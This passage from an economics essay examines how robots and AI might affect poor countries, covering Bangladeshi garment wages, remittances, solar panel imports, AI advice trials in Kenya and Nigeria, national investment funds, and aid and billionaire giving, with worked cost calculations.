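So far there is very little evidence that robots will ever sew for less than workers in poor countries. Garment factories in Bangladesh still employ about four million people, most of them women, and clothing makes up more than four-fifths of the country's exports. Machines cut cloth and knit sweaters well, and in the 2010s a sweater factory in Dhaka replaced hundreds of knitters with German machines. But robots still handle cloth badly during sewing because it stretches and folds under the needle. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in the 2010s, then closed both within a few years and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia.

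Low wages also protect these jobs. In late 2023 Bangladesh set the minimum wage in garment factories at 12,500 taka a month, then worth about $113, or 55 cents an hour for a 48-hour week. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock.

| | American worker | Bangladeshi garment worker |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $30 | $0.55 |
| Pay the robot saves in a year | $263,000 | $4,800 |
| Time to repay a $30,000 robot | 6 weeks | 6 years |
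| Time to repay a $5,000 robot | 1 week | 1 year |

These figures leave out electricity and repairs, which would add to the robot's cost, and assume that it can sew as fast as a person. Judging by them, American warehouses would automate years before garment factories in Dhaka. But low wages protect Bangladeshi workers' jobs only until robots get cheap and skilful enough, and the workers can't compete by accepting much lower pay, because they already earn little more than they need to live.

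AI may threaten exports of office work sooner, because a company can replace office workers with software without buying any robots. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services.

### Migrants' wages and mines

Many people from poor countries earn more by working abroad. The World Bank estimates that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times all official aid. In Nepal, these remittances equal about a quarter of GDP.

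The Argument's columnist expects automation to destroy the best political case for admitting poor migrants, which is that their work can benefit both them and the host country. If nobody needs workers, admitting poor migrants means supporting them, and voters have never liked paying benefits to foreigners. The columnist concedes that care work may be an exception, but citizens who had lost other jobs would compete with migrants for it.

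A country that could sell neither goods nor labour might still sell minerals. The column warns that this could make the resource curse more violent, because an automated mine would depend less on miners than on a government permit. A successful coup would therefore bring great wealth, and everyone outside the ruling group could end up with nothing. Congo's copper and cobalt would probably become more valuable if the world built billions of robots, but that alone would not entitle the Congolese to any of the money.

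### Panels, advice and cheap robots

Poor countries can also buy machines, and they have begun with solar panels. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, twice as much as the year before, according to the energy think tank Ember. African countries imported 15 gigawatts from China in the year to June 2025, a rise of 60%. Sierra Leone's imports could generate about three-fifths as much electricity as the country produced in 2023. Ember estimated that savings on diesel could repay the cost of a panel in Nigeria within six months.

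Competition among Chinese factories made solar panels cheap, and shopkeepers and farmers bought them. No aid programme or world government organised this. It is the best evidence so far that abundance in one country can reach poor people in another through ordinary trade.

These imports are still small. Averaged over day and night, 15 gigawatts of panels produce about 3 gigawatts, or 2 watts for each African. If imports stayed at that level, the panels would wear out long before Africans had close to 500 watts each. If imports kept growing by 60% a year, reaching 500 watts each would take about eleven years, but few industries grow that fast for so long. Around 600 million Africans still have no electricity, and many of them cannot pay for a panel and battery up front.

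In Pakistan, households with money and a suitable roof were the first to gain from solar power. As they bought less from the grid, power companies had to recover their fixed costs from fewer sales, which put upward pressure on poorer customers' bills.

AI advice can be even cheaper than panels, because people need only a phone to receive it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI assistant over nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it, but the share of patients who said they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which has an interest in good results.

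The World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's help. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, which the researchers compared to 1.5–2 years of ordinary schooling. The pupils in the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

Advice helps most when people can act on it. A chatbot can tell a farmer which fertiliser to use, but she may not be able to afford it. In another experiment, researchers gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

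Another reader of the column suggested that a village could pool its money for a robot and use the proceeds to buy more. Suppose a robot costs $13,500, the price of Unitree's small humanoid today, and does work worth $4,800 a year, the cost of staffing one job around the clock at a Bangladeshi garment worker's wages. If the village reinvested everything, its robots would double about every two years, and ten robots would become more than 300 within ten years. But today's $13,500 robots can't do that work. When they can, foreign companies will buy them too, and competition will reduce what the village earns from each one. The village would do best to have its robots make things for its own use, such as food and houses, because these would still be useful if their price fell to almost nothing. It would need land and electricity for this.

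### Buying a share of the machines

When Patel asked Imas and Trammell what India or Nigeria should do, Imas said economists had badly neglected the question. He could imagine AI spreading quickly and helping poor countries catch up, but also rich countries making everything they now import, which would leave poor countries with nothing to sell.

Trammell's main advice was to buy a share of the AI economy now, either through a national fund or by subsidising citizens who want to invest. If machines make capital very productive, small savings could soon buy a great deal. He would not rely on investment alone, because if AI advanced slowly, a country would regret not having taught its people to use it. Patel doubted that retraining would work well, since bad schools are one reason countries are poor. Imas answered that poor countries sometimes skip a stage of development, and gave the example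 that Nigerians use mobile banking much more than Germans do.

Nigeria's output is about $1,000 per person. If its government put 1% of that into a fund each year for ten years, it would save about $100 per person. If the fund then grew a hundredfold, it would hold $10,000 per person and could pay everyone 4% of that, or $400 a year, indefinitely. For many families this would be a large increase in income. But the $10 per person set aside each year is not much less than the government spends on each person's health care, so children might die for lack of medicine while the fund grew.

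The fund would also have to buy shares in the right companies before their prices rose. Patel said that Nigeria probably owns little of the AI company Anthropic or the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and that a fund tracking large American companies would miss those that are still private. Trammell thought this problem was manageable because, excluding the smallest companies, private companies make up well under 20% of the total value of American companies.

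Imas thought much would depend on whether AI resembled electricity or social media. Power companies sell to everyone, and most of the benefit goes to the people who use the electricity, whereas the owners of social media platforms kept most of the profits. Models that anyone can download make an outcome like electricity's more likely. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of these were about three months behind the best closed models. But Nigeria has few of the computers needed to run them.

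A foreign government could also freeze a poor country's shares or block their dividends. In 2021, after the Taliban took power, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held there. A poor country that lived on dividends from American robot companies would have little bargaining power if Congress decided to stop the payments.

### Who would pay?

Rich countries have never given poor ones very much. Official aid came to $212 billion in 2024, according to the OECD, or 0.33% of donor countries' income, less than half the UN target of 0.7%. After adjusting for inflation, aid was 7% lower than the year before, and the OECD expected it to fall by another 9% to 17% in 2025, when the United States closed its main aid agency. The 2024 total was equivalent to about $30 for each person in developing countries.

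Ending extreme poverty would not take much more money. If each of 800 million people lacks a dollar a day, the gap is about $290 billion a year, or less than half a percent of donors' income. It would be smaller at market exchange rates, because a dollar buys more in poor countries. Reaching the right people would raise the cost, especially in wars, but giving cash works well. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households in western Kenya. Researchers found that the local economy grew by about $2.50 for every dollar given, while prices rose by only about 0.1%. Donor countries can therefore already afford to close the gap, and robots would mainly make it cheaper for them.

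Private donors might not need to wait for governments. In his 2024 essay on AI and power, Laine imagined American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people abroad. He calculated that if their wealth doubled 16 times, that 1% would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

Giving $500,000 to each of 8.2 billion people would take $4.1 quadrillion. Forbes put the wealth of American billionaires at $6.8 trillion in March 2025. One percent of that, $68 billion, would have to grow about 60,000-fold to reach $4.1 quadrillion, which takes just under 16 doublings. It would need to grow far less to pay a dollar a day to 800 million people for ever, which an endowment of about $7.3 trillion earning 4% a year could do.

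| What 1% of the billionaires' wealth would pay for | Growth needed | Doublings | Years, if wealth doubles every 1.2 years | Years, at 3% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 for everyone, once | 60,000-fold | 15.9 | 19 | 370 |
| A dollar a day for 800 million people, for ever | 107-fold | 6.7 | 8 | 160 |

The 1.2-year doubling time is Binder's main estimate for a robot economy that reinvests all its output, so hungry people would get nothing from it until the reinvestment ended. The first row also runs into physical limits. If energy use grew 60,000-fold along with wealth, it would exceed six times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so most of the growth would have to come from using energy more efficiently or from industry in space. Laine specified that he meant wealth measured by how much of what people need it could buy, so a rise in share prices alone would not count. Even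 then, $500,000 might not buy a house in Lagos, because everyone else there would have $500,000 too.

The least certain assumption is that the billionaires would give the 1%. Some already give far more. In 2025 Bill Gates promised to give away almost all his fortune by 2045, and his foundation works mostly in poor countries. But only about 6% of American charitable giving goes to international causes. And if Trammell is right about people who never tire of capital, a growing share of the wealth would probably belong to people who prefer to reinvest it.

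Sen classed charity as a "non-entitlement transfer" because the recipient has no right to it. If Malawi owned shares in a robot company, it could sue for a dividend it was owed, but Malawians living on a billionaire's gift of 1% could not sue him if he stopped giving.
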